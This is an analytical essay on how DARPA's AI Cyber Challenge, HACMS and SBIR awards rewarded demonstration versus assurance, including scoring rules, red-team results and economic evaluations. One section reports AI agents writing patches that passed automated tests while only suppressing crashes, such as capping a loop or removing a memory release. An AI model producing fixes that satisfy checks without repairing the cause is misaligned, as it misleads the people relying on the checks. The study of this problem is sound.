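DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) sets out the scoring rule. A system could prove a flaw by submitting an input that reliably crashed the program, which was worth 2 points. A patch that fixed a flaw was worth 6. Judging correctly whether a bug report was true earned 1 point. These values fell steadily as time passed, to half at the deadline:

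value = full points × (0.5 + time remaining / (2 × total time))

A system could also pair a crash input with the patch that fixed it, which added half their combined value. It lost the same amount for a wrong pairing. A system that found, patched and paired a flaw immediately would earn 2 + 6 + 4 = 12 points, or 6 if it did so at the deadline. One that only found the flaw would earn 2 at most. DARPA mainly rewarded repairs, and finding a flaw mattered mostly as a step towards fixing it.

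The points for each challenge were then multiplied by

1 − (1 − r)⁴

where r is the share of the team's submissions to that challenge that were accurate. The fourth power makes this very forgiving until accuracy becomes poor. A team that was right 90% of the time lost about 0.01% of its points. At 50% it lost about 6%, and at 40% about 13%.

Guessing could therefore raise a team's score. Suppose a team had earned 30 points from five accurate submissions. Three wrong patches would lower its score by about 0.6 points, while a single early guess with a one-in-ten chance of success would add about 0.6 points on average. Zhang and colleagues say the organisers wanted to discourage spam while leaving room for experiment. A volunteer who maintains the software would probably have less patience than the organisers for three bad patches in every eight submissions.

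The scoring also penalized delay only lightly. In a 12-hour challenge, a patch lost a quarter of a point for each hour of delay. An extra hour of testing would raise a patch's expected score if it increased the chance of passing from 80% to 84%, even before counting the accuracy multiplier. Teams therefore had good reason to test their patches, up to the point where they expected the scorer to accept them.

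### How the scorer checked a patch

The organisers applied each patch separately to the original program, rebuilt the program, and ran all the available functional tests to see whether it still worked. A patch that failed those tests scored nothing but did not reduce the team's accuracy, because programmers normally revise a patch after a failed test.

After the deadline, the patch had to stop every known crash input for the flaw, whether it came from the organisers or any of the seven teams. DARPA also banned what it called "Superman defenses", unrealistic patches that hide a flaw rather than repair it. For example, a patch could stop a program from freeing the same piece of memory twice by preventing it from freeing any memory at all. Reviewers could examine patches after the round and reject any that broke the rules.

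Sharing crash inputs let teams test their rivals' patches. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025) notes that these inputs could defeat other teams' patches and reduce those teams' accuracy. Submitting several inputs for the same flaw did not reduce a team's own accuracy, but the team could lose some points because only the last input scored, and its value had fallen by then. Competition thus produced some of the evidence about patches that one might expect it to discourage. DARPA also limited secrecy by requiring teams to release their systems as open source.

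This made the check much stronger than a single demonstration, though its strength varied. In the scoring guide's example, a patch for one flaw had to stop five crash inputs from four sources, while a patch for another had to stop only one. A patch could pass the second check even if an untested input could still trigger the flaw. A formal proof could have ruled that out, and DARPA commissioned such proofs in another programme, HACMS.

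Some useful work earned no points. Systems could submit explanations of what they had found, and the organisers considered giving special recognition to patches that barely slowed the software down, but neither affected the ranking. According to the guide, such qualities were subjective to score or outside the contest's focus. This is close to what the multitask model predicts, except that DARPA deliberately left this work unscored.

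### The results

The scored round lasted about 143 hours, and DARPA announced the winners in August 2025. Together, the seven systems found 54 planted flaws and patched 43. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gave the total number of planted flaws as 70, so the systems had found 77% and patched 61%. According to a note in DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the administrator later corrected the total to 63, which raised the shares to 86% and 68%.

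Counts of the real flaws also differ. DARPA announced 18 flaws and 11 patches on the day of the awards, while it was still reporting flaws to the software's maintainers. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 flaws, of which teams patched 12. Their count comes from the full competition database, so it probably includes flaws that the organisers had not confirmed or told apart by then.

Planting flaws makes it possible to count how many a system missed, which can't be done for the unknown flaws in real software. But the 86% figure counts a planted flaw as found if any of the seven systems found it. A user would normally install only one system, and the figure is weak evidence about any single one. Trail of Bits, which came second, found 28 flaws, at most 44% of the number planted. The winner, Team Atlanta, proved 43, at most 68% of the number planted, since some may have been flaws that were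 already in the software.

| Team | Final score | Points lost to inaccuracy | Patches counted | Share accurate | Prize in final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 0.4 | 37 | 84% | $4 million |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 0.6 | 24 | 79% | $3 million |
| Theori | 210.7 | 16.3 | 63 | 32% | $1.5 million |
| All You Need Is a Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 13.5 | 60 | 23% | None |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 0.1 | 11 | 100% | None |
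| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 0.3 | 4 | 75% | None |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1.1 | 3 | 33% | None |

### How Theori lost $1.5 million

Before the accuracy multiplier, Theori had 227.0 points and Trail of Bits had 220.0. The multiplier took 16.3 points from Theori and 0.6 from Trail of Bits, which left Theori 8.7 points behind. Theori therefore finished third instead of second and won $1.5 million instead of $3 million.

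After penalties, Theori earned 101.6 points from 63 patches, while Trail of Bits needed only 24 patches to earn 100.9. In this case the prize paid a large sum for accuracy, even though the multiplier looks mild.

Theori's actual penalty for inaccurate submissions was 7.2%. Team Atlanta calculated nearly 10% because it applied the formula to the accuracy of all Theori's submissions together, while the rules applied it to each challenge separately. Many of Theori's bad patches came in bursts on one or two challenges, so they had little effect on its score elsewhere.

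The multiplier also influenced how teams built their systems. Three of the systems could write a patch without first finding a crash input, which is riskier because there is no crash input to test the patch against. Zhang and colleagues found that all three delayed such patches to reduce penalties. Theori's system waited at least 45 minutes, for example, and Lacrosse's waited until half an hour before the deadline. Team Atlanta's system could also write such patches, but the team chose not to use them.

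Even so, accuracy could not make up for doing less. Shellphish had all 11 of its patches accepted and came fifth, while Theori won $1.5 million with two-thirds of its patches counted as inaccurate. This ranking makes sense if the buyer wants as many flaws fixed as possible and can easily discard bad patches. But most buyers would probably prefer Shellphish if software applied the patches automatically.

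### Staying up for 143 hours

Team Atlanta's winning margin came mostly from keeping its system running. The organisers released the challenges in seven phases. Trail of Bits' system showed no activity after the third, and Theori's showed none after the fourth. Lacrosse's system produced more than 1,200 crash inputs for a single flaw, then ran out of resources and crashed. 42-b3yond-6ug lost most of its patch points because of a bug in its submission software.

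Many of the later challenges contained flaws that were easy to find. Zhang and colleagues ran basic tools on each planted flaw separately, and each tool solved about half of them. They concluded that a system that applied basic techniques reliably would have finished in the top three. Several of the researchers work at Georgia Tech, which was part of the winning team, and others work at a company that helped run the contest, so they had some interest in a flattering account. However, their conclusion is based on logs and scores, and a system that had stopped running probably could not have won.

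The contest therefore rewarded reliability, although reliability was not in the scoring rule. A system that had to work unattended for six days could not win with one lucky run. Teams and organisers also used the practice rounds to find and fix problems that would otherwise have caused failures in the final. Safety work and capability seem to support each other here, as they do in the multitask model when γ is negative. But the final was a single run on one set of machines, and even the winning system failed on every challenge based on one Java project.

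### Patches that passed and were still wrong

In the same analysis, the researchers tested what automatic checking misses. They gave two AI agents the crash input for each planted flaw and asked them to write a patch. One was Claude Code, a general programming agent, and the other was MultiRetrieval, a simple agent specialised in patching. Both used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025. A computer checked whether each patch built, stopped the crash and passed the functional tests. Two independent reviewers then examined the patches that passed.

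They rejected 20 of Claude Code's 53 patches (38%) and 26 of MultiRetrieval's 57 (46%). Some of these patches suppressed the crash and left the cause in place. For example, an agent might cap the number of repetitions in an endless loop without correcting the loop. One patch to an image library stopped the crash but produced the wrong colours along the edges of pictures. Another removed a command that released memory, so the program leaked memory instead.

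DARPA's check was stricter because it used crash inputs from every team, and it would probably have caught some of these patches. It would have had trouble catching the image library patch, because crash inputs can't reveal a wrong colour and only a functional test that checks for one can.

The finalists' patch accuracy ranged from 23% to 100%, but those rates are not directly comparable with the reviewers' results. They come from the contest's own counts, in which a patch was inaccurate if it failed to fix a flaw or if the scorer chose another patch in its place. So a harmless patch could count against a team, and an accepted patch could still contain a mistake that no test covered. Shellphish's 100% also comes from only 11 patches. Zhang and colleagues attribute it partly to strict filtering, which included five minutes of automated attacks on each patched program, and partly to which flaws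 the system happened to patch.

These results are all from 2025 models, and AI has improved a great deal since. By late 2026, leading models could often do work on their own that would take a skilled programmer a full day. They would probably write fewer bad patches, so the 38% and 46% figures are poor guides to current systems. The checking is still weak, because a functional test catches only the mistakes that someone wrote it to catch. The mistakes that better models still make may also be harder for reviewers to spot.

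### A safety property, up to a point

The AI Cyber Challenge is evidence that prizes can reward more than new abilities. It aimed to make software safer, and it weighted a patch three times as heavily as a proven flaw. It tested patches against rivals' attacks, and its penalty for inaccuracy was large enough to change who came second. DARPA could also use the planted flaws to measure what the systems missed, which most demonstrations do not allow.

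But the contest rewarded a fairly narrow property. To score, a patch had to stop the known crash inputs from triggering one flaw, and the program still had to pass its tests. This did not show that the repair was right in every case or that the program had no other flaws. The guide defined a flaw as something that could crash the program through the organisers' test software, so a security hole that only leaked data would have earned nothing unless that software turned the leak into a crash.

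Fairness is a better explanation for this limit than the cost of human review. Reviewers can disagree about whether a repair is good enough, and in a contest where 8.7 points decided who received an extra $1.5 million, a single disputed patch could have changed the result. An automatic score is easier to defend to the loser. DARPA did let human judges decide the Urban Challenge, but they were applying a published driving code, and there is no equally settled code for what makes a good patch. Cost would not have prevented human review. Zhang and colleagues checked the two agents' patches in two person-weeks. At that rate, one person could have reviewed all 202 patches in the finalists' accuracy counts in about a month, a trivial expense for a contest with more than $29 million in prizes.

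## What did DARPA get when it commissioned assurance directly?

While DARPA was running the Cyber Grand Challenge, it also ran a managed programme on software security called High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS). The programme began in 2012 and paid chosen teams to write vehicle software that hackers could not break into, and to prove mathematically that the most important parts were secure.

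The two schemes shared an agency and a field and overlapped in time, but this is not a controlled comparison. The contestants repaired flaws in existing software, while the HACMS researchers wrote new software to avoid them. DARPA also had good reason to expect HACMS to work. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017), written by people who ran it, says that two earlier projects were crucial to the decision to fund it. One was seL4, a small operating-system core with a proof that its code matches its specification. The other was CompCert, a compiler with a similar proof. DARPA therefore knew of a promising method and of people who could use it, and theory favours paying for work in advance under those conditions. If HACMS produced better assurance than the contests, this head start may explain part of the difference.

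### Separate teams to build, attack and integrate

Blue teams of researchers built the software, and a red team led by the non-profit Draper Laboratory attacked it. Boeing's engineers then integrated the new methods into the Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot.

The researchers developed their methods on a hobby quadcopter whose code everyone in the programme could read. Only people connected with Boeing could see the helicopter's code, so the company could adopt the methods without revealing its secrets.

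The red team first spent six weeks attacking the unmodified vehicles and found serious flaws in all of them. It could connect to the quadcopter in flight, tell it to ignore its operator, crash the operator's computer and take control. Boeing's engineers were confident that their helicopter was immune, according to DARPA's *HACMS*. *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*, by Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, who built the new software, reports that the red team broke into the helicopter within an hour.

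The blue teams then worked in three 18-month phases. At the end of each phase, they gave the red team working vehicles, source code and design documents. The red team checked whether it could break into the vehicles and whether they still did their job.

| Stage | What the red team could do | Result on the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Attack the original software | Took control of both |
| Phase 1 | Attack the rewritten quadcopter by radio | Did not get in |
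| Phase 2 | Attack by radio, and from inside the camera software with full administrator rights | Destroyed the camera software but could not affect flight |
| Phase 3 | Plant malware through a maintenance device or the camera | Could not spread the malware or change the helicopter's route in the flight tests |

In the first phase, researchers rewrote about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code. The rewrite initially reduced the quadcopter's capability, and only about 80% of its satellite waypoint navigation was working when the red team received it.

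Few owners of a military system could afford to replace nearly all its software, so the second phase tested a cheaper approach. The researchers left the camera software unverified and used seL4 to confine it to its own partition. Boeing flew the helicopter with HACMS code 18 months earlier than planned, and the safety pilot noticed no difference in how it handled.

The red team also attacked the helicopter in flight with two pilots on board. DARPA writes that it was willing to risk their lives, though a safety pilot could override the autonomous controls. In one attack, the red team tried to spread a virus from a rigged USB device through the communications computer. In another, it tried to use hostile camera software to send the helicopter into simulated forbidden airspace. Both attacks failed against the final software.

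Cofer and colleagues call the red team "friendly adversaries" because it reported faults early enough for the builders to fix them in the next phase. In the AI Cyber Challenge, rivals' attacks counted against a patch only after the deadline, when its makers could no longer improve it.

### What the researchers proved and assumed

The researchers proved that the quadcopter's software was memory-safe, which rules out attacks that trick a program into reading or writing memory it should not access. They also proved that the software would discard any malformed or unauthenticated message. Software that discarded every message would meet that requirement too, so they proved that any valid message reaching the quadcopter would eventually take effect at the motor controller.

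The existing seL4 proof guaranteed isolation between partitions. The researchers also proved the correctness of the helicopter's geofence, which keeps it inside a set area, and of the software that determines whether it is on the ground.

This was far from a proof that either aircraft would fly safely. The helicopter's flight-control computer kept an unverified commercial operating system. The builders accepted this because the computer running seL4 stood between the flight-control computer and the outside world. The tool that assembled the final software was also mostly unverified.

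The proofs also relied on the hardware being correct and on trusting every authorised user, even one who ordered the aircraft to crash, so an attacker who stole a user's identity could give the same order. The guarantee about valid messages applied only to messages that arrived, and jamming could block them. The original threat model excluded physical access to the vehicle, although the later tests included a saboteur with a USB device.

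CompCert, a partly verified compiler, provides some independent evidence of how reliable such proofs are. In 2011, researchers who tested compilers with random programs reported 325 bugs, including some in CompCert. The CompCert bugs were in a part the proof did not cover and in the model of the hardware. In six years of computer time, the researchers found no case in which the verified part produced wrong code.

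### What the red team still found

DARPA says that nobody has yet hacked the HACMS system, and hackers at the DEF CON security conference also failed to break into the quadcopter. The red team's final report, Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017), credits the blue teams with unprecedented security against many important kinds of attack, but says that vulnerabilities remained.

Some failures came from wrong specifications. One aircraft violated its geofence, and the red team found a way to make a ground vehicle crash into obstacles because its software had a poor model of how fast the vehicle could slow down. A proof that software meets its specification cannot catch a mistake in the specification. Cofer and colleagues write that the red team found no exploitable vulnerabilities in the rebuilt parts of either aircraft, which is hard to reconcile with the geofence violation unless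 they meant only faults in the code.

Draper also found that people who were not experts in the tools sometimes believed they had stronger guarantees than they did, and built insecure systems as a result.

Other flaws were in communications. HACMS had ruled much of communications security out of scope early on, and Draper calls the remaining flaws there an "unsurprising result". So a managed programme can neglect whatever falls outside its goals, much as a contest neglects what its scoring rule doesn't reward. But a manager can widen the goals between phases more easily than a contest organiser can rewrite published rules. HACMS widened its goals when it moved from radio attacks to attacks from inside the vehicle.

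Even with these gaps, HACMS produced stronger assurance than DARPA's contests. Skilled attackers with the source code failed to break the verified parts. The proofs also covered inputs the attackers never tried, whereas the AI Cyber Challenge's checks could not cover untested inputs.

### Slow adoption

Fisher and colleagues hoped that HACMS would lead military agencies to ask for proofs of correctness in their contracts, that companies would learn to supply them, and that the same skills would then improve civilian products such as pacemakers. HACMS researchers carried out studies with military programmes for ground robots, transport vehicles, ship controls, weapons and satellites.

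Eight years later, *DARPA touts 'formal methods' for nipping cyber disasters in the bud* (Albon, 2025) reported that adoption had been limited and that DARPA was urging defence managers to use the idle tools. "Formal methods" is the general name for such mathematical techniques. Kathleen Fisher, who by then led DARPA's information office, blamed "learned helplessness", in which officials assume that software will have holes and pay billions of dollars to fix them after attacks.

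*Correct by Construction for LSCOA* (Mills, Kapadia and Price, 2025), by writers who work with the Army and DARPA, describes the successes as "disparate, small-scale and largely unharnessed by the services". The Army used formal methods on a light off-road vehicle in a DARPA test in 2024. In June 2025, the Air Force became the first organisation to name a weapon system for Capstone, DARPA's new series of joint pilots. It chose the MQ-9 Reaper drone, partly because it expected less technical and cultural resistance there, according to DARPA's *Accelerating cyber resilience* (2025). Lower resistance makes the Reaper a sensible place to start, but success there would be weaker evidence that the methods can spread to more difficult programmes. DARPA was also preparing pilots with the Army, the Navy and NASA.

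*Provable Security* (Shull, 2026), a briefing by the Pentagon official responsible for advanced computing and software, reports that by May 2026 DARPA's formal-methods work had led to more than 20 successful transitions into military acquisition programmes. A Senate committee had ordered the Pentagon to write a strategy for wider use, which Shull's office was still developing. Shull was also still asking industry how to describe such requirements in a contract and how to tell whether the work had succeeded. The contracts that Fisher and colleagues had hoped for were clearly not routine fourteen years after HACMS began.

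Shull lists four obstacles to using the methods. The methods need specialists and unusual tools that are hard to fit into ordinary development, and too few people have the expertise. Managers believe the cost and delay would be prohibitive. Policy also gives managers no clear guidance or reward for using them.

Shull calls the belief about cost a misconception, but it had some basis. Proving seL4 correct took 11 person-years and about 480,000 lines of proof for 10,000 lines of code. The team spent another nine person-years on the tools. AI can now write much of a proof like this, so it would probably take far less work today. There are also cheaper methods, whose weaker guarantees may be good enough for many programmes. Shull's office has proposed five levels, from an automatically produced description of a system's architecture to full proofs of correctness and security. His evidence that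 formal methods help in ordinary military purchasing is still thin. He cites a 2025 assessment of one product, which found benefits for cost, quality and schedule. The Capstone pilots, which should run until 2028, will collect more data.

DARPA has also set up an accelerator for these tools, which complicates the claim that accelerators reward demonstration. *Resilient Software Systems Capstone* describes 18-month projects in which tool developers work with defence contractors. A red team assesses a military system, the developers apply their tools, and a second assessment measures the tools' effect and the effort they required. An accelerator can evidently pay for evidence about security. But DARPA had already spent more than a decade developing the methods, so this accelerator only has to help spread them.

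### What makes a DARPA programme transition

Slow adoption is not unique to assurance. In *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2015), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the US Congress's auditor, examined how DARPA technology moves into regular use, or "transitions". DARPA successfully completed 150 programmes between 2010 and 2014, but it defined and tracked transition so inconsistently that GAO could not reliably report how many had transitioned. Shull's count of more than 20 transitions could have the same problem, since he does not define the term.

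GAO then studied a random sample of ten programmes and identified four factors behind successful transitions. The two most important were military or commercial demand for the technology and a link to a field in which DARPA had a sustained interest. Both were generally visible from the start. The other two, which appeared later, were actively working with likely users and achieving clearly defined technical goals.

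HACMS did well on three of these. DARPA's interest lasted, and its *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* lists nine other research programmes in the same area. Boeing's engineers worked with the researchers throughout, and the red team's failures showed that the main technical goal had been met. HACMS lacked strong demand from buyers. This fits GAO's view that demand matters most. However, GAO studied only ten programmes, too few to settle the question, and did not analyse assurance separately.

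GAO also found that DARPA treated transition as a secondary priority and left it largely to programme managers, who had little training in it. DARPA's programmes typically last three to five years, which is short compared with the time the HACMS methods have taken to spread. GAO recommended regular reviews of transition plans, more training and wider sharing of technical data. The Pentagon declined to make the changes, and GAO closed all three recommendations as not implemented.

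Other evaluations of DARPA and its imitators have been more favourable. Potomac Institute's *Transitioning DARPA Technology*, a 2001 study done under a DARPA contract, counted more than 120 products or technologies in fielded systems over forty years and called the record excellent. The National Academies later reviewed ARPA-E, the energy research agency modelled on DARPA, and found that companies it had supported later raised $15.2 billion from private investors, according to E&E News' *Trump funding cuts threaten US energy innovation, National Academies warns*. Both figures measure adoption or investment, so an unsafe technology that sold well would increase them as much as a safe one. Renaissance Philanthropy's *Internationale benchmark van gecoördineerde onderzoeksprogramma's* (2026), written for the Dutch government, compares six agencies of this type but concentrates on how they operate.

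### Systems with learned components

HACMS mostly dealt with software that people had written and could specify. A machine-learning component is harder, because nobody writes down rules for how it should recognise an obstacle. DARPA took on this problem in 2017 with its Assured Autonomy programme, which sought continual assurance.

Researchers built tools to analyse a system before use, monitors to watch it while it ran, and safe responses for when a monitor detected trouble. DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes tests on three kinds of vehicle after the first 18 months.

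Boeing worked with the University of California, Berkeley, and two companies on a system to taxi an aircraft along an airfield. In a live test, the system detected an obstacle and steered around it. When the researchers obscured the camera or added noise to its images, the system detected the problem and stopped the aircraft until it could continue safely.

The Army and HRL Laboratories used an off-road vehicle. HRL built a mathematical model of the learned components, with computer-checked proofs of safety. The proofs applied to the model and would be little use if the vehicle behaved differently, so HRL also built a monitor that measured how far the vehicle departed from the model. HRL also verified a method for telling ground from obstacles in laser-scanner data, and the vehicle used it to follow a planned path.

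Northrop Grumman, Vanderbilt University and the University of Pennsylvania worked on an undersea vehicle that inspected structures on the seabed without a map. The reported gains were mainly in capability. The vehicle needed much less time and energy, and it did in one mission what would normally take several.

The first-phase results are more like demonstrations than one might expect from an assurance programme. DARPA reported what the vehicles did in particular tests but gave no failure rates. The proofs and monitors are a different kind of evidence, but they covered only selected components and hazards. Sandeep Neema, who managed the programme, said important work remained before anyone could use the technology in the real world. The second phase was meant to cover more hazards and cope better with changing environments.

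Assured Autonomy also left behind tools and a research community. *Assured Autonomy (Briefing Charts)* lists a public toolbox, safety workshops and a competition in neural-network verification. The programme helped to create the competition, which rewards proofs that a network's output will stay within set limits for every input in a stated range, such as every slightly altered version of a photograph.

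Formal methods rely on programs called SAT solvers, which work out whether any combination of true and false values can satisfy a long logical formula. Researchers compete every year to solve the most problems in a fixed time. On the same 2011 computer, the best solver from 2002 took about 1,000 seconds to solve 80 problems, while the best from 2011 took 40 seconds. Fisher and colleagues count this kind of automation among the reasons that a programme like HACMS had become feasible. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the competition, but the contest rewarded better tools for proving things, so capability and assurance conflicted little in this case.

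### Robustness, guarantees and red teams for AI

DARPA has since commissioned more work on the reliability of AI. GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception), which began in 2019, funded defences against inputs designed to fool machine-learning systems. AIQ (Artificial Intelligence Quantified) is closer to assurance in the strict sense, because it seeks mathematical guarantees about what an AI system can do and when it will fail. Britain's research agency ARIA has a related aim in its Safeguarded AI programme.

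SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) pays for red teams. Mills and colleagues describe its purpose as turning techniques for attacking AI into practical ways of assessing emerging military systems. A buyer could use a successful attack to identify what needs fixing, but a failed one would be weaker evidence of security than it was in HACMS, where there were also proofs about the code.

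Two other programmes on their list aim to make AI systems easier to trust by design. ANSR combines machine learning with explicit reasoning, and SAFRON seeks ways to ensure that robots controlled by large general-purpose AI models follow their operators' instructions. In September 2025, Mills and colleagues listed SABER, ANSR and SAFRON as new and urged the Army to help set their direction. If GAO is right that demand at the start matters most, the Army's interest could be as important as the research in determining whether anyone uses the results.

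## What do evaluations of SBIR awards measure, and what do they find?

The evidence from DARPA comes from a few dissimilar contests and programmes. SBIR, the US programme for small businesses, makes thousands of awards a year under common rules, so economists can compare firms that won awards with similar firms that just missed out. Economists have learned a lot about which awards lead to later contracts and investment, but much less about whether the technology was safe.

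### How SBIR works

Congress created SBIR in 1982. Federal agencies that spend at least $100 million a year on outside research must set aside 3.2% of that money for the programme, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Small Business Research Programs Reauthorized After Six-Month Lapse* (2026). Eleven agencies take part. A smaller, related programme, Small Business Technology Transfer (STTR), funds joint projects between small firms and research institutions, and official figures often combine the two. GAO's *Small Business Research Programs* (2025) counted about $4.5 billion in new awards from both programmes in fiscal year 2023, just over half of it from the Department of Defense.

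Applicants must be for-profit firms, mainly American-owned, with no more than 500 employees. A Phase 1 award pays a firm to find out whether its idea is feasible, and a larger Phase 2 award pays for development, often of a prototype. The normal limits are $305,000 for Phase 1 and $2 million for Phase 2, according to an essay by Gail Cohen, Maryann Feldman and Scott Stern in Issues in Science and Technology (2026). In Phase 3 the firm finishes the product and sells it. SBIR doesn't fund this phase, but agencies can buy from the firm without holding another competition.

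An agency could ask for assurance at any of these stages, for example by writing a topic that requests a testing method or by withholding a Phase 3 contract until it has seen evidence of reliability. But the phases only take a firm from a feasible idea to a prototype and then to a customer.

Open topics, in which firms propose their own ideas, accounted for about half of all awards in 2023. Four agencies used only open topics, four used only conventional ones, and three used both. But the labels are unreliable. GAO found that at three agencies, more than a third of the topics labelled conventional were as broad as topics other agencies called open.

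### The lapse and the new law

Congress let the programmes' authority expire on 30 September 2025, and agencies stopped making new awards, according to Crowell & Moring's *SBIR/STTR Programs Reauthorized After Six-Month Lapse* (2026). On 13 April 2026, President Trump signed a renewal that runs until 30 September 2031. A stoppage of more than six months is hard on any small firm, and it is the opposite of the long-term commitment that is best in Manso's model for research that will probably fail at first.

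The new law lets agencies with large SBIR budgets make "strategic breakthrough" awards of up to $30 million. A firm needs an earlier Phase 2 award, market research showing that its technology is effective, and matching money from new private investors or other government sources. For a defence award, the technology must also meet a readiness requirement, and a senior official must commit to including it in future budget plans. These conditions mostly test demand for the technology, although officials could count reliability as part of readiness.

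The Air Force has since reopened its competitions around priority areas such as small drones. The director of AFWERX, the Air Force's innovation office, said the aim was to align companies with "validated demand", according to DVIDS's *AFWERX, SpaceWERX open new SBIR/STTR solicitations following reauthorization*.

### The trouble with comparing winners and losers

Agencies try to pick the best applicants, so winners would probably do better than rejected applicants even if the money made no difference. Josh Lerner's 1999 study, *The Government as Venture Capitalist*, dealt with this by matching award winners with similar firms that had won nothing. The winners grew faster over a decade, but only in places where venture capitalists were already active. Scott Wallsten's 2000 study, *The Effects of Government-Industry R&D Programs on Private R&D*, found that the awards displaced firms' own research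 spending dollar for dollar.

Matching only accounts for differences that researchers can see, such as size and location, but an agency's reviewers see much more. *Financing Innovation* (Howell 2017) addresses this problem by using the Department of Energy's rankings of applicants, including those it rejected.

Suppose 14 firms enter a competition and the budget covers three awards. The firms ranked third and fourth are probably very similar, and with a slightly larger budget both would have won. If quality alone drove later success, outcomes would rise smoothly from the bottom of the ranking to the top. A jump between the highest-ranked loser and the lowest-ranked winner, repeated across many competitions, suggests that the award caused it. Economists call this comparison regression discontinuity.

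### Why energy awards attracted investors

Howell found that a Phase 1 award roughly doubled a firm's chance of later raising venture capital. In an early version of the study, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell 2014), the chance rose from 10% to 19%. Awards also increased patenting, revenue and survival, and the effects were stronger for firms short of money.

The awards seem to have worked because firms spent them on prototypes. In a passage quoted by ITIF (2017), a think tank, Howell writes that the money pays for proof-of-concept work "that reduces investor uncertainty about the technology". Howell concluded that the effect probably does not come from investors treating an award as a sign that government experts approved of the firm.

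This is fairly direct evidence that early SBIR awards fund demonstration, and that demonstration is enough to attract investors. The investors may also have learned something about reliability from the prototypes, but the study recorded only whether they invested.

Howell's later summary, NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, reports that Phase 2 awards, though larger, had no measurable effect except a small increase in patents weighted by citations. Almost 40% of Phase 1 winners never applied for Phase 2, and these were disproportionately firms that had raised venture capital. Phase 2 rules barred firms that had changed their business strategy or were mostly owned by investors. Phase 2 gives a firm the time and money for serious testing, so venture-backed firms were often doing any such testing outside the programme.

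### The Air Force's natural experiment

*Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) uses the same method to compare open and conventional SBIR competitions. Until 2018 the US Air Force ran only conventional ones, with requests as narrow as a replacement for silver paint on advanced aircraft. It then added open competitions, in which a firm could propose anything it thought the Air Force might need.

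The two kinds of competition ran at the same time and used the same review process. Several officials independently scored each proposal on its technology, team and commercial potential. The Air Force added up the scores and funded proposals from the top until the money ran out, so no single official could easily get a favourite funded. The cutoff was also close to arbitrary. Comparing winners with losers, 81% of applicants had at least one sub-score that overlapped with the other group's, so a loser might have beaten a winner on technology, for example.

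The main sample contains 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an SBIR award. The researchers followed them until January 2023. Leaving out the adjustments for rank and score, their model is

outcome = β₁ × award + β₂ × award × open + topic effects

where "award" is 1 for winners and "open" is 1 for open topics. The effect of winning a conventional award is β₁, and the effect of winning an open award is β₁ + β₂. For later military contracts, β₁ was −8.6 percentage points and β₂ was 20.0, so an open award raised the chance of a contract by 11.4 points.

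| Outcome after the competition | Average for all applicants | Effect of a conventional award (points) | Effect of an open award (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military contract outside SBIR | 16.6% | −8.6 | +11.4 |
| Venture capital | 9.2% | −0.6 | +11.8 |
| Any patent | 11.2% | −8.7 | +8.9 |
| Patent of above-median originality | 3.6% | −1.4 | +7.0 |
| More than one further SBIR award | 3.1% | +9.3 | −0.7 |

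Open awards therefore did much better on every outcome the Air Force wanted, while conventional awards increased only the chance of winning more SBIR awards. That increase is statistically weak in the main sample but much firmer in 14,743 conventional proposals from 2003 to 2016, where winning raised the chance of further awards by 5.7 percentage points. Conventional awards showed no benefit on the other outcomes in those earlier years either, so their poor results were not simply due to open competitions taking the best projects.

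The sizes of these gaps are less certain than their direction. The 20-point gap in military contracts has a standard error of 9.6, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 39 points. The main sample also includes only six open competitions, compared with 328 conventional ones. Across all 21,365 proposals since 2003, the gap in contracts was smaller, at 9.4 points, but still statistically significant.

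### What an open award paid for

Open awards were smaller and shorter, at about $50,000 for three months, compared with $150,000 for nine months. The firm had to show that it could develop a product with an Air Force partner who might buy it, and it submitted a white paper or report at the end.

A report of this kind is not strictly a demonstration, because no system has to perform a task. Howell and colleagues think that open awards worked largely because start-ups could show investors that a very large customer was interested. Investors in energy firms seem to have learned from an award that a technology might work, and investors in Air Force suppliers that somebody might buy it, but neither group needed to learn how often the technology would fail.

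The speed of some later contracts shows the same thing. Aevum, which designs rockets launched from drones, won a $50,000 open award in July 2019 and a $4.9 million Air Force launch contract that September. Two months of work on a feasibility report can't have added much to the evidence that its rockets were reliable. The Air Force may have had other evidence, but the contract would count as a success in the study either way.

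Like an accelerator, open topics provide small awards and help in finding a customer. Howell and colleagues compare them with the open call run by the UK's Defence and Security Accelerator.

### Did open topics just attract better firms?

About 10% of applicants to open competitions had already raised venture capital, compared with 2% of applicants to conventional ones, and more of them were based in places like the San Francisco Bay Area. If the benefits came entirely from attracting such firms, the Air Force could have recruited them without changing its topics.

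The researchers first adjusted for each firm's age, size and type of technology, which hardly changed the results. They then split the sample by age. The gap in military contracts was larger among older firms, the opposite of what one would expect if young start-ups explained it. The gap in venture capital was 22 points among younger firms and almost zero among older ones, so that benefit does seem to depend on who applies.

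They also looked at 507 firms that had applied for conventional awards before applying for an open one. Among these firms, winning an open award raised the chance of a military contract by 15.1 percentage points and of a highly original patent by 10.7 points, after the same adjustments. The effect on venture capital was smaller and no longer statistically significant.

An earlier draft by Howell and colleagues also compared the open competitions with two other defence reforms from 2018. Those reforms attracted similar firms through faster contracting and outreach to start-up hubs, but they kept specific topics and had smaller effects.

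The researchers estimate that, under the most cautious assumptions, unmeasured differences could account for about half of the gap in contracts and venture capital. That would still leave a substantial advantage for open topics.

### Broader conventional topics did better

Some conventional topics are less specific than others. The researchers measured this by using software to turn each proposal's summary into a list of numbers representing its content, then checking how much the proposals for each topic varied. A topic that attracted very different proposals probably left firms more freedom.

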